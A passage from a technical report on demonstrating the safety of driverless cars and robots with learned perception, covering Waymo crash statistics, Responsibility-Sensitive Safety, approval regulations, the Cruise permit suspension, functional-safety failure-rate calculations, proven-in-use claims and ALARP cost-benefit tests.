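Chance can't plausibly explain reductions of this size, but figures for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so having none is strong evidence of a real reduction. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 15% of the time.

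The average also combines crash types with different reductions. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed analysis, found the same 96% reduction for intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

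Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the comparison independently, by another method, in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

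Both studies favour Waymo, but their benchmarks for human drivers differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Adjusting for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from geography, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive and Teoh and colleagues use the whole urbanised area. Waymo's own injury crash rate in the city is 0.67 per million miles, a tenth of its benchmark and about half of theirs. The choice of benchmark affects this comparison far more than sampling error does, but a confidence interval doesn't account for it.

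Other features of the comparison favor Waymo to an unknown extent. The human drivers include drunk and distracted people, and Waymo's cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so the similar reduction in airbag crashes suggests that empty seats are not the main explanation. The data also combine many software releases, so they describe the past fleet better than the current release.

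### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo's mileage is almost exactly the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths. Waymo's cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both, other vehicles hit the Waymo car. With two fatal crashes, the same calculation requires 578 million miles.

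The national death rate is also the wrong comparison for city streets. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have none a third of the time. The absence of fatal crashes in Waymo's record in that study was therefore weak evidence about its fatal crash rate.

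Over 271.3 million miles, the same rate gives six fatal crashes. If Waymo had exactly two, the best estimate of its rate would be a third of the human rate, but the 95% upper limit would be 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human figure, so the data wouldn't quite rule out equal rates. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough to reach a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. The claim in the title of Zipper (2026), *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is fair for deaths but hard to defend for injuries in the cities that the two studies cover.

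Scenario testing can add some evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Every scenario involved a mistake that a human driver had made, so the test can't show how often the software would cause a fatal crash that no human driver would have caused.

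### Proving the driving decisions

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, argued in 2017 that companies should stop trying to validate driving decisions statistically. They put the human death rate at about one per million hours and assumed that society would accept only machines a thousand times safer. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about a billion hours of driving, or some 30 billion miles. Each new version of the planning software would need another 30 billion miles, because other drivers react to what the car does and data recorded with the old version would no longer apply.

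Their alternative, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), is a set of rules under which a car can't cause a collision if it follows them and its sensing is correct. The best-known rule gives the minimum gap to the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B.

The minimum safe gap between a rear car travelling at v_r and a front car travelling at v_f is a worst-case reachability calculation. It is the farthest the rear car could travel before stopping, minus the shortest distance in which the front car could stop. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b, while the front car brakes at B. If the result is negative, any gap is safe. For two cars at 20 metres a second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is 40.4 metres.

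The proof depends on its input values. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking from 4 to 3, it needs 58.8 metres and the 40.4-metre gap isn't safe. In 2019, Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast showed that slopes, curves and changing friction can break the simple formula's assumptions. With very cautious values, the car leaves gaps so large that other drivers keep moving into them. The standard IEEE 2846, which grew partly out of RSS, lists the assumptions that a safety model must make about other road users but doesn't fix their values.

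A second objection is that RSS guarantees only that the car won't be to blame. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues attributed to driverless Waymo cars, another vehicle hit the Waymo, so the rule about following distance doesn't cover those 13 crashes.

RSS also can't keep a safe distance from a car that the network doesn't detect. Mobileye's researchers accept that sensing needs statistical validation, and propose to reduce the data required by using separate sensing systems that seldom fail together. They estimate that about 10⁵ hours of data could then replace 10⁹. That reduction depends on the systems failing almost independently, an assumption that has often proved wrong in software. The approach is still useful because it removes driving decisions from the statistical claim, which then has to cover only perception.

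In 2020, Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff described a car that computes a reachable set as it drives, containing every position that other road users could legally reach in the next few seconds. The car follows a plan only if it has an emergency manoeuvre that avoids all of those positions. The bounds are sound for road users who obey the assumed rules. Safety cases for commercial vehicles seem to have made little use of reachable sets. Waymo and the lorry developer Aurora have both published outlines of their safety cases, and neither outline rests a main claim on one. An engineer who wants to put a coverage claim into a vehicle safety case has no well-known commercial example to follow.

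### What approval law asks for

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving driverless vehicles in the EU. It gives an indicative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

At 25 miles per hour, a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American average. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes 30 million hours of driving without a death. A recital in another European Commission regulation (2026) describes the existing route to market as a small-series scheme, limited to 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. If 1,500 cars each drove 12 hours a day, they would take four and a half years to accumulate those hours. The rate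 can therefore serve only as a starting point for validation targets of the kind ISO 21448 describes, not as something to demonstrate on the road before approval.

The United Nations has moved further from relying on a single number. Its forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, numbered 185, requires manufacturers to present a safety case, run a safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service. In March, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these measures than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs.

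The forum adopted parallel technical rules for countries, such as the United States, that don't use UN type approval. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, notes that the draft sets no single performance figure. The draft calls for tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and draft guidance for both documents includes a framework for judging a simulator's credibility. A coverage claim from simulated runs would fit easily into such a safety case, but the manufacturer has to justify its own ε, and the authority has to judge that justification without a number to compare it with.

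Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that approved vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes the roads safer than they would otherwise be. In June 2025, the government said it would implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

A careful and competent driver is a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, and much harder to turn into a crash rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive while careful and competent. Waymo reports the same difficulty with its benchmark of a driver who is unimpaired and looking at the hazard. Engineers can, however, define such a driver for particular scenarios. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier regulation on automated lane keeping, includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that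 another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. A system passes if it avoids the collisions that this driver would avoid. The result depends on the chosen scenarios, but the test doesn't require hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet.

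California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main stated reasons were that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said the video Cruise first showed officials ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff had not told them about the dragging.

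Crash statistics did not decide the case. Cruise had published comparisons that put its crash rate well below that of human ride-hail drivers, and a table of crashes would list this one as a collision that another driver started. Outsiders couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate themselves because they didn't have its mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, but couldn't turn that count into a rate. Without mileage, researchers can compare only the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for all the companies that report crashes.

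The regulator based its decision on what the car did after the impact and how the company disclosed it. The car's behavior exposed a gap in testing, since a car with an excellent record of avoiding collisions can still do the wrong thing with a person underneath it. The incomplete disclosure made the rest of Cruise's evidence harder to trust, because a regulator who sees only part of one video has reason to wonder what else is missing. In 2024, Cruise paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for leaving the dragging out of crash reports, and it admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

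## Robots and machinery: dangerous-failure rates and proven in use

Regulators of driverless cars increasingly ask for a safety case and leave the failure rate to the manufacturer, but makers of factory robots still have to calculate a failure rate. For each safety function, such as stopping the robot when a person steps into its cell, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 require a *PFH*, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. In this example, a failure is dangerous if the robot would keep moving with a person in the cell. Unnecessary stops don't count because they are only a nuisance.

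### The calculation for a protective stop

ISO 13849 works from four inputs, which the engineering firm NewTec defines in *ISO 13849 Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinen*:

- the *category*, which describes how the parts are arranged and what happens after a fault (in category 3, no single fault may disable the function);
- the mean time to dangerous failure of each part;
- the *diagnostic coverage*, the share of dangerous faults that the system detects by itself;
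- the measures against a common cause that disables two redundant parts together.

Designers usually look up the result in a table or enter the data in a free program, IFA's *Software-Assistent SISTEMA*. IEC 62061 gives equations instead, which make it easier to see how the result is calculated.

Suppose a laser scanner watches the floor around a robot. When someone enters, a safety controller opens two contactors, heavy switches wired so that either one cuts power to the motors. This happens 30 times an hour, 16 hours a day, 240 days a year, or 115,200 times a year. Contactors wear out with use, so the manufacturer states the number of operations after which 10% of them have failed dangerously. A typical figure is 1.3 million. The mean time to dangerous failure is then

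1,300,000 / (0.1 × 115,200) ≈ 113 years,

which is a failure rate λ of about 10⁻⁶ per hour. A single contactor would use up the whole allowance for performance level (PL) d. For two contactors, IEC 62061 gives

PFH = (1−c)² [λ² · DC · T₂ + λ² · (1−DC) · T₁] + cλ.

DC is the diagnostic coverage, T₂ is the time between self-tests, T₁ is the working life, and c is the share of failures that disable both contactors at once. (The standards write β for c, which is unrelated to the β in a coverage claim.) The terms in square brackets give the rate at which one contactor fails and the other follows before anyone repairs the first.

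With DC = 99%, a self-test at every stop, a working life of 20 years (175,200 hours) and c = 5%, separate failures contribute about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and common causes 5 × 10⁻⁸, for a total of 5.2 × 10⁻⁸. Without self-tests, the total would be four times higher. If the scanner contributes 8 × 10⁻⁸ and the controller 10⁻⁸, the whole function has a PFH of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, or one dangerous failure in seven million hours, which is well within PL d.

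The PFH covers only whether the robot stops, and a separate worst-case reachability calculation for the person covers whether it stops soon enough. ISO 13855 assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so if the robot needs half a second to stop, the scanner has to detect the person at least 0.8 metres away, plus an allowance for outstretched arms.

### A network that works as built

A camera and a neural network that recognises people could replace the scanner. If the camera and its processor break down as rarely as the scanner did, the PFH stays at 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. But if the network also misses one person in 1,000, perhaps because they are crouching, then with 30 entries an hour the robot fails to stop for somebody every 33 hours, or about every second working day.

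None of the four inputs reflects this. The network doesn't wear out, so its λ is zero, and so is every term that contains λ. A second processor running the same network produces the same wrong output. Self-tests that check the memory or compare the two processors detect no fault.

*ISO/TR 13849-3*, published in 2026 as part of *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems*, doesn't help either. Its method is more flexible, allowing working lives other than 20 years and redundant channels that differ from each other, but it still models hardware as moving between working and failed states at constant rates.

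The standards' requirements for software are mostly about how to develop it. SIST (2021), the Slovenian edition of IEC 62061, leaves the design of complex programmable subsystems to IEC 61508. Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that IEC 61508 sets no explicit numerical reliability requirement for software, because it classes software failures as systematic. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that the software nonetheless inherits a reliability requirement from the safety function it serves. They know of very few cases in which anyone has demonstrated to assessors that software meets such a requirement.

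A laser scanner can also miss a person without being broken. The PFH does not cover such misses, so the manufacturer tests the scanner separately on objects of a set size and darkness. A comparable test for a network is hard to design, because people vary in appearance in far more ways than test cylinders do.

An engineer could add the missing term by hand, as entries per hour multiplied by ε. To keep the total below 10⁻⁶, the network may miss at most one entry in about 35 million. Showing this at 95% confidence requires about 105 million entries without a miss, or 3.5 million hours at this robot. ISO 13849 has no procedure for this, so the developer and the assessor would have to agree on one.

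### Industrial, mobile and balancing robots

ISO 10218 sets the required level for each safety function of an industrial robot. The previous edition generally required PL d with category 3. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition largely drops this blanket rule and lists almost every conceivable safety function with its own level. It also puts small robots in a separate class, Class I. In a commentary for Mitsubishi Electric, Taczała gives the limits for this class as a mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres a second. Robots above these limits are Class II.

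A network that only chooses which part to pick up does not perform a safety function under these rules. If the robot relies on the network to detect people, the whole detection function must reach the required level, but the calculation used to show this does not account for the network's errors.

Standards for mobile robots are less settled. In June 2026, ISO had a working draft for industrial mobile robots other than driverless trucks, and its revised standard for service robots was in the final approval phase. It also had a committee draft for legged and other self-balancing robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO noted in the proposal for that standard that such machines were already in use, although no ISO safety standard covered them.

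Cutting power is also less effective as a protective stop for robots that have to balance. It removes most of the danger from a robot arm, but a humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A safe stop then requires a controller that keeps the robot upright or lowers it to the ground, and in many legged robots that controller is learned. A claim about where the robot can end up during the stop would therefore be a claim about the safety function itself, and contactor data would provide very little evidence about it.

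### What counts as proven in use

A developer with a large fleet may prefer to argue from operating experience. Under IEC 61508, a component is *proven in use* if its past operation without dangerous failure is enough evidence of its integrity. Cristal Standards (2026) lists the main conditions: a documented and stable history, a matching environment, no significant design change during the period, and a record of how every field failure was classified and investigated. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) adds firmware revision records and a way to tell safe failures from dangerous ones.

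A successful proven-in-use claim can replace only the standard's design requirements against systematic faults, according to IEC guidance reproduced in Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*. The developer still has to quantify random hardware failures and show how the system behaves when it detects a fault.

Annex D of part 7 of the standard gives the number of hours, using the zero-failure rule. For a dangerous-failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for safety integrity level (SIL) 2, the developer needs 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours at 95% confidence or 4.6 × 10⁶ at 99%. SIL 3 requires ten times as many hours. The taxiing developer's 13,809 simulated runs amount to 1,381 hours.

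Ladkin and Littlewood began their paper after an industry query about Annex D, which they found sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors had also told Ladkin that a sizeable number of developers simply wanted to "put in the numbers". In one scenario, a client wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of 10⁸ failure-free hours, when only 3 × 10⁷ hours are required. Ladkin and Littlewood object that the numbers are valid only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. The manufacturer's records omit that mode because nobody regards it as normal operation. A new application that occasionally produces the combination will fail, even though its inputs otherwise match the history.

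They also argue that the same long sequences of inputs would have to occur again, which they consider implausible. The mathematics doesn't require that. The taxiing aircraft may never receive the same image twice, but its test runs can still support a claim about the next run if both come from the same distribution. The developer has to show that the process generating the inputs hasn't changed, which is difficult for a camera in a new warehouse.

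Unreported failures are a less obvious problem. If the network misses a person while the robot is turning away, nothing happens and nobody reports it. If only one missed person in 100 leads to a report, then 3 million hours without a report show only that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ per hour, a hundred times worse than the apparent result. Ladkin therefore requires that every failure be detected, including those masked by other failures. A robot fleet would need a second sensor to come close to that.

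In 2016, IEC limited proven-in-use claims for software to SIL 1 and SIL 2 in a technical specification, part 3-1 of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. It also noted that analogue inputs can make such claims difficult to support, and a camera image begins as an analogue input. The third edition of the main software part, IEC (2026), incorporates this specification and extends it to the two higher levels of systematic capability. IEC has also rewritten Annex D with new explanations and examples. Voting on both parts closed on 13 November 2026.

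### Hours after an update

A fleet of 2,000 warehouse robots, each using a network to detect people for 16 hours a day, would accumulate 32,000 hours a day and could reach 3 million failure-free hours in 94 days. If the developer then retrained the network, those hours would all have come from the previous version.

After retraining, the hours logged by the cameras, processors and contactors still count towards hardware failure rates. Under a strict reading, the network's own count returns to zero, because retraining is a design change and nobody can identify a part of the network that stayed the same. If the developer retrains every month, each version collects only 960,000 hours, which support a rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence. That is enough for SIL 1 but not SIL 2, however many years the fleet has been running.

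If the robots recorded images whenever a person came near, the developer can recover some of the history by replaying those images through the new network. A network that detects every person in them has passed the same test as the old one, as long as the developer didn't train it on those images. This is a serious restriction, because developers often retrain on images from service to fix what went wrong there. They would have to set part of the log aside from the start. Replay also can't test closed-loop behavior, because if the new network makes a robot brake earlier, the robot will then record images that aren't in the log.

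The new network can also run on the robots alongside the old one, without controlling anything, so that the fleet collects hours for it before release. This still takes 94 days, but no one depends on the untested network in the meantime. The closed-loop problem remains, since the old network decides where the robots go.

Conservative Bayesian inference can also give partial credit for an old network's record. If an assessor is 95% sure that the old network's dangerous-failure rate was at most 10⁻⁷ per hour, and 90% sure that, if so, the new one is no worse, then the assessor is at least 85.5% sure that the new network's rate is at most 10⁻⁷. Under the worst prior that fits this belief, the assessor needs 1.3 million failure-free hours to be 95% sure that the rate is below 10⁻⁶, less than half of what the zero-failure rule requires. If the assessor is only 50% sure that the new network is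 no worse, the method requires 3.4 million hours, so the old record does not reduce the testing needed.

So the credit depends almost entirely on the evidence that retraining did no harm. Replay results are better evidence of that than average accuracy, which can hide worse performance on, say, people in dark clothing.

The safety claim is simpler to make about a component the developer doesn't retrain. If a laser scanner with its own controller stops the robot, the scanner's operating record still applies after the network changes, but the assessor should check that the scanner faces comparable demands. A network that drives the robot faster or closer to people will trigger the scanner more often and leave it less room to stop the robot.

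### Sorting AI by use and by technology

To decide how much extra evidence an AI component needs, ISO and IEC's technical report TR 5469 classifies AI by how a system uses it and by how well existing methods can assure it. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for a warehouse robot |
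|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, can make decisions automatically | The network stops the robot when it sees a person |
| A2 | In the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | The network reports that the scanner's window is dirty |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development | A tool that helps design the safety function |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Route planning that changes how often the scanner has to act |
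| D | Separated so that it can't affect the safety function | Stock counting on an isolated computer |

Technology Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. Class II requires additional methods to fill the gaps. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. One component can fall into several classes. The ordinary C++ libraries that run a network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

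BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft scope for the third edition of IEC 61508's first part, applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software together with TS 22440. It doesn't cover Class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a SIL. A developer with a coverage claim therefore needs to persuade an assessor that the network is Class II. The report lists statistical evaluation among its control measures, so coverage evidence could be part of that argument, along with evidence about the data and the operating conditions.

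ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, succeeds TR 5469 and is meant to turn that report's guidance into requirements. ISO and IEC have planned three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. A catalogue entry dated May 2024 lists it as a working draft.

The example scheme in TR 5469 permits only offline learning, during development, at every usage level except D. The reason, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, is that a function that keeps improving in service moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. A monthly update can have the same effect if nobody repeats the tests.

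### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that a third party must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Another is machines with such systems built in.

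It isn't clear whether a network that stays fixed after training is self-evolving. In *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, the testing company Intertek says that even a system with fixed parameters may qualify if training made it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells assessments, so it has an interest in that reading. But a manufacturer who wrongly assumes that fixed networks don't qualify will have placed a machine on the market without the compulsory assessment.

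The regulation also requires that the control system of a self-evolving or autonomous machine not make it act outside its defined task and movement space, which resembles a reachability claim. It specifies no permitted probability, so a developer who shows that 99.9% of runs stay inside would have to explain why the remaining 0.1% is acceptable, whereas a conventional limit on the robot's axes meets the requirement directly. Manufacturers must also enable recording of safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. These records could be used for replay if they include enough of the camera's input.

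The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt further requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, according to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026, puts these requirements in the Machinery Regulation alone, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### What a certificate covers

The label "safety-certified" on a robot with learned vision often refers to a conventional safety channel outside the neural network. For example, a warehouse robot may use neural networks to recognise shelves and plan its route, while a certified laser scanner stops it near people. The scanner's certificate covers only the stop, so it provides no evidence about the networks.

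Cameras can also be part of a certified function. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland certified FreeMove, a system from Veo Robotics, to PL d, category 3. FreeMove used 3D cameras to work out which parts of the space around a robot were occupied, and it treated space hidden from the cameras as possibly containing a person. A blocked view therefore slowed or stopped the robot. The certified method was based on measured distances and didn't depend on a network recognising people.

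An assessor should check which safety function the certificate covers, at what level, and which components and versions are inside the certified boundary. If the network is outside the boundary, the developer can retrain it without affecting the certificate, but can't cite the certificate as evidence of what the network detects. If the network is inside, the assessor needs to know which set of weights TÜV or another body examined, and what the developer has to repeat before installing a new set.

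## When a residual risk is tolerable: ALARP

A robot with a certified protective stop will still occasionally hit someone, even if the stop's failure rate is within the limit. In Britain, the employer must then reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This is the duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and its standard test comes from a coal-mining case.

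### The collapsed roadway

Mr Edwards was walking along an underground roadway when part of it collapsed and killed him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 made mine owners liable for insecure roadways unless they could show that securing them was not reasonably practicable. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. His widow's claim reached the Court of Appeal.

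In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The defence succeeds only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A measure is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice is slightly greater than the benefit, and an owner who can't estimate the risk has trouble using the defence.

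### Three regions

The tolerability limits originated in the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended giving the public an account of the risks that the authorities tolerate. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published one in February 1988. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the approach to all workplace hazards.

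| Region | Yearly risk of death, workers | Yearly risk of death, public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops or changes, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | The employer reduces the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million | HSE seldom requires more, but the legal duty remains |

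HSE describes these figures as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the risk of death at work in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was 1 in 12,984, far below the limit for workers. It is therefore easy to show that a risk is in the tolerable region, and most of the argument is about whether the risk is ALARP.

Employers usually decide whether a risk is ALARP by starting with recognised good practice rather than a calculation. HSE expects this whatever the estimated risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard has to be there however briefly anyone uses the machine. If the robot standards require a protective stop, an employer can't justify leaving it out by calculating that it isn't worth the money. Calculation matters more where good practice is missing or inadequate, which is often the case for learned controllers.

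### A sensor for 200 workers

Suppose a site's robots run for a total of 500,000 hours a year among 200 workers. The developer has 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous contact, which supports an upper bound of 10⁻⁶ contacts per hour at 95% confidence. If one contact in 100 is fatal, the yearly risk of death for the average worker is at most

500,000 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 / 200 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵,

or 1 in 40,000. This is in the tolerable region, so the employer has to consider further measures.

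One option is a £200,000 sensor that would remove 90% of the risk for ten years. At the upper bound, the site would have 0.05 deaths in that time and the sensor would prevent 0.045 of them, at a cost of £4.4 million per death prevented. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000. The sensor therefore costs 1.96 times what it gains. (Discounting future benefits would raise the ratio slightly.)

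The law doesn't set the ratio that counts as gross. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which advises inspectors of major-hazard sites such as chemical plants, gives rough values. An employer may reject a measure only if it costs at least one or two times its benefit when the risk is nearly broadly acceptable, and at least ten times when the risk is close to unacceptable. In between, inspectors use their judgment. Under that guidance, the employer should fit the sensor, because the ratio is only 1.96 at a risk of 1 in 40,000.

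The upper bound is higher than the most likely contact rate. Engineers often use as their best estimate the rate that would produce a record with no contacts half the time, which is ln(2) divided by 3 million hours, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

| | Upper bound | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous contacts per hour | 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Yearly risk of death per worker | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
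| Deaths prevented in ten years | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Cost per death prevented | £4.4 million | £19.2 million |
| Cost divided by benefit, deaths only | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Cost divided by benefit, with injuries | 0.7 | 2.8 |

If we count only deaths, using the best estimate reverses the decision, because a cost 8.5 times the benefit is probably grossly disproportionate for a risk this close to the broadly acceptable region.

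The last row shows why the employer shouldn't count only deaths. HSE values an injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more at £45,600. If all the non-fatal contacts cause injuries like that, preventing them is worth twice as much as preventing the deaths. At the upper bound, the sensor's benefit then exceeds its cost. At the best estimate, the ratio of 2.8 is open to argument, and since the employer has to prove gross disproportion, the safer course is to fit the sensor.

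In its guidance for major-hazard sites, HSE asks for "cautious best estimates", which match neither column exactly. The upper bound is the right figure for checking the risk against a limit, because the employer needs to be confident of meeting it. Comparing costs and benefits strictly requires the average over all plausible rates, which depends on a prior. An employer can report both columns and, if the decision depends on which one is used, defend the choice.

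More testing could also change the answer. With ten times as many clean hours, the upper bound would fall to 10⁻⁷ and the ratio for deaths would rise to about 20. The employer could then reject the sensor even though the robots were as dangerous as before. Similarly, HSE notes that inspecting a critical component reduces uncertainty about whether it will fail, but doesn't make failure less likely unless someone acts on the findings.

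The average over 200 workers can also understate the risk to some of them. HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, often the one most exposed. If ten maintenance technicians account for half of the contacts, their risk at the upper bound is 1 in 4,000 a year, ten times the average. The employer would then need a considerably higher ratio to justify leaving out the sensor.

HSE's guidance requires employers to compare every option with the same starting point and to adopt all the options that are reasonably practicable. The employer therefore cannot avoid the sensor by installing something cheaper first. Suppose a £20,000 warning light would halve the risk. With the light in place, the sensor would prevent only half as many deaths, and its ratio of cost to benefit would double to 3.9. Under the guidance, the employer must still assess the sensor against the risk without the light.

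Employers use such calculations to reject measures. Godfrey and Hines (2026), of Britain's rail regulator, report in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* that Network Rail, which runs most of the country's tracks, used its new cost-benefit tool on three recommendations from accident investigators. It decided against changing existing train-protection equipment after a collision near Salisbury, but went ahead with two improvements to how it manages trees and plants beside the track. The regulator's 2025 review had found that rail companies tested reasonable practicability inconsistently.

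### The French and German tests

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes ALARP together with a French and a German principle. The French one, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than a comparable existing one, though it can be worse in some respects. The robots, at 0.005 deaths a year, would pass if they replaced forklift trucks that killed 0.01 people a year at this site, and the employer wouldn't need the sensor. They would fail if they replaced fenced robots that killed 0.001. Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers work in much the same way.

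Germany's *minimum endogenous mortality* principle sets a fixed limit instead. Children aged about 5 to 15 have the lowest death rate of any age group, which the standard gives as 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. One technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵ a year. The robots' risk is 2.5 times this limit at the upper bound but within it at the best estimate.

The German figure may be out of date. In HSE's statistics for 1999, the British death rate from all causes was 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ for boys aged 5 to 14 and 1.15 × 10⁻⁴ for girls of the same age. A twentieth of the average of these two rates is 6.5 × 10⁻⁶, which the robots' best estimate only just meets.

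Neither principle requires the employer to keep looking for improvements after passing. ALARP does, which makes it more demanding for a system that is already fairly safe. Its result is also harder to predict, because it depends on what else the employer could have done and what that would have cost.

### The software at Sizewell B

Sizewell B was the first British nuclear power station to rely on software for its main protection system, which shuts down the reactor when something goes wrong. The operator had to persuade the regulator to accept a probability of failure for a complex program, much as the developer of a learned controller must.

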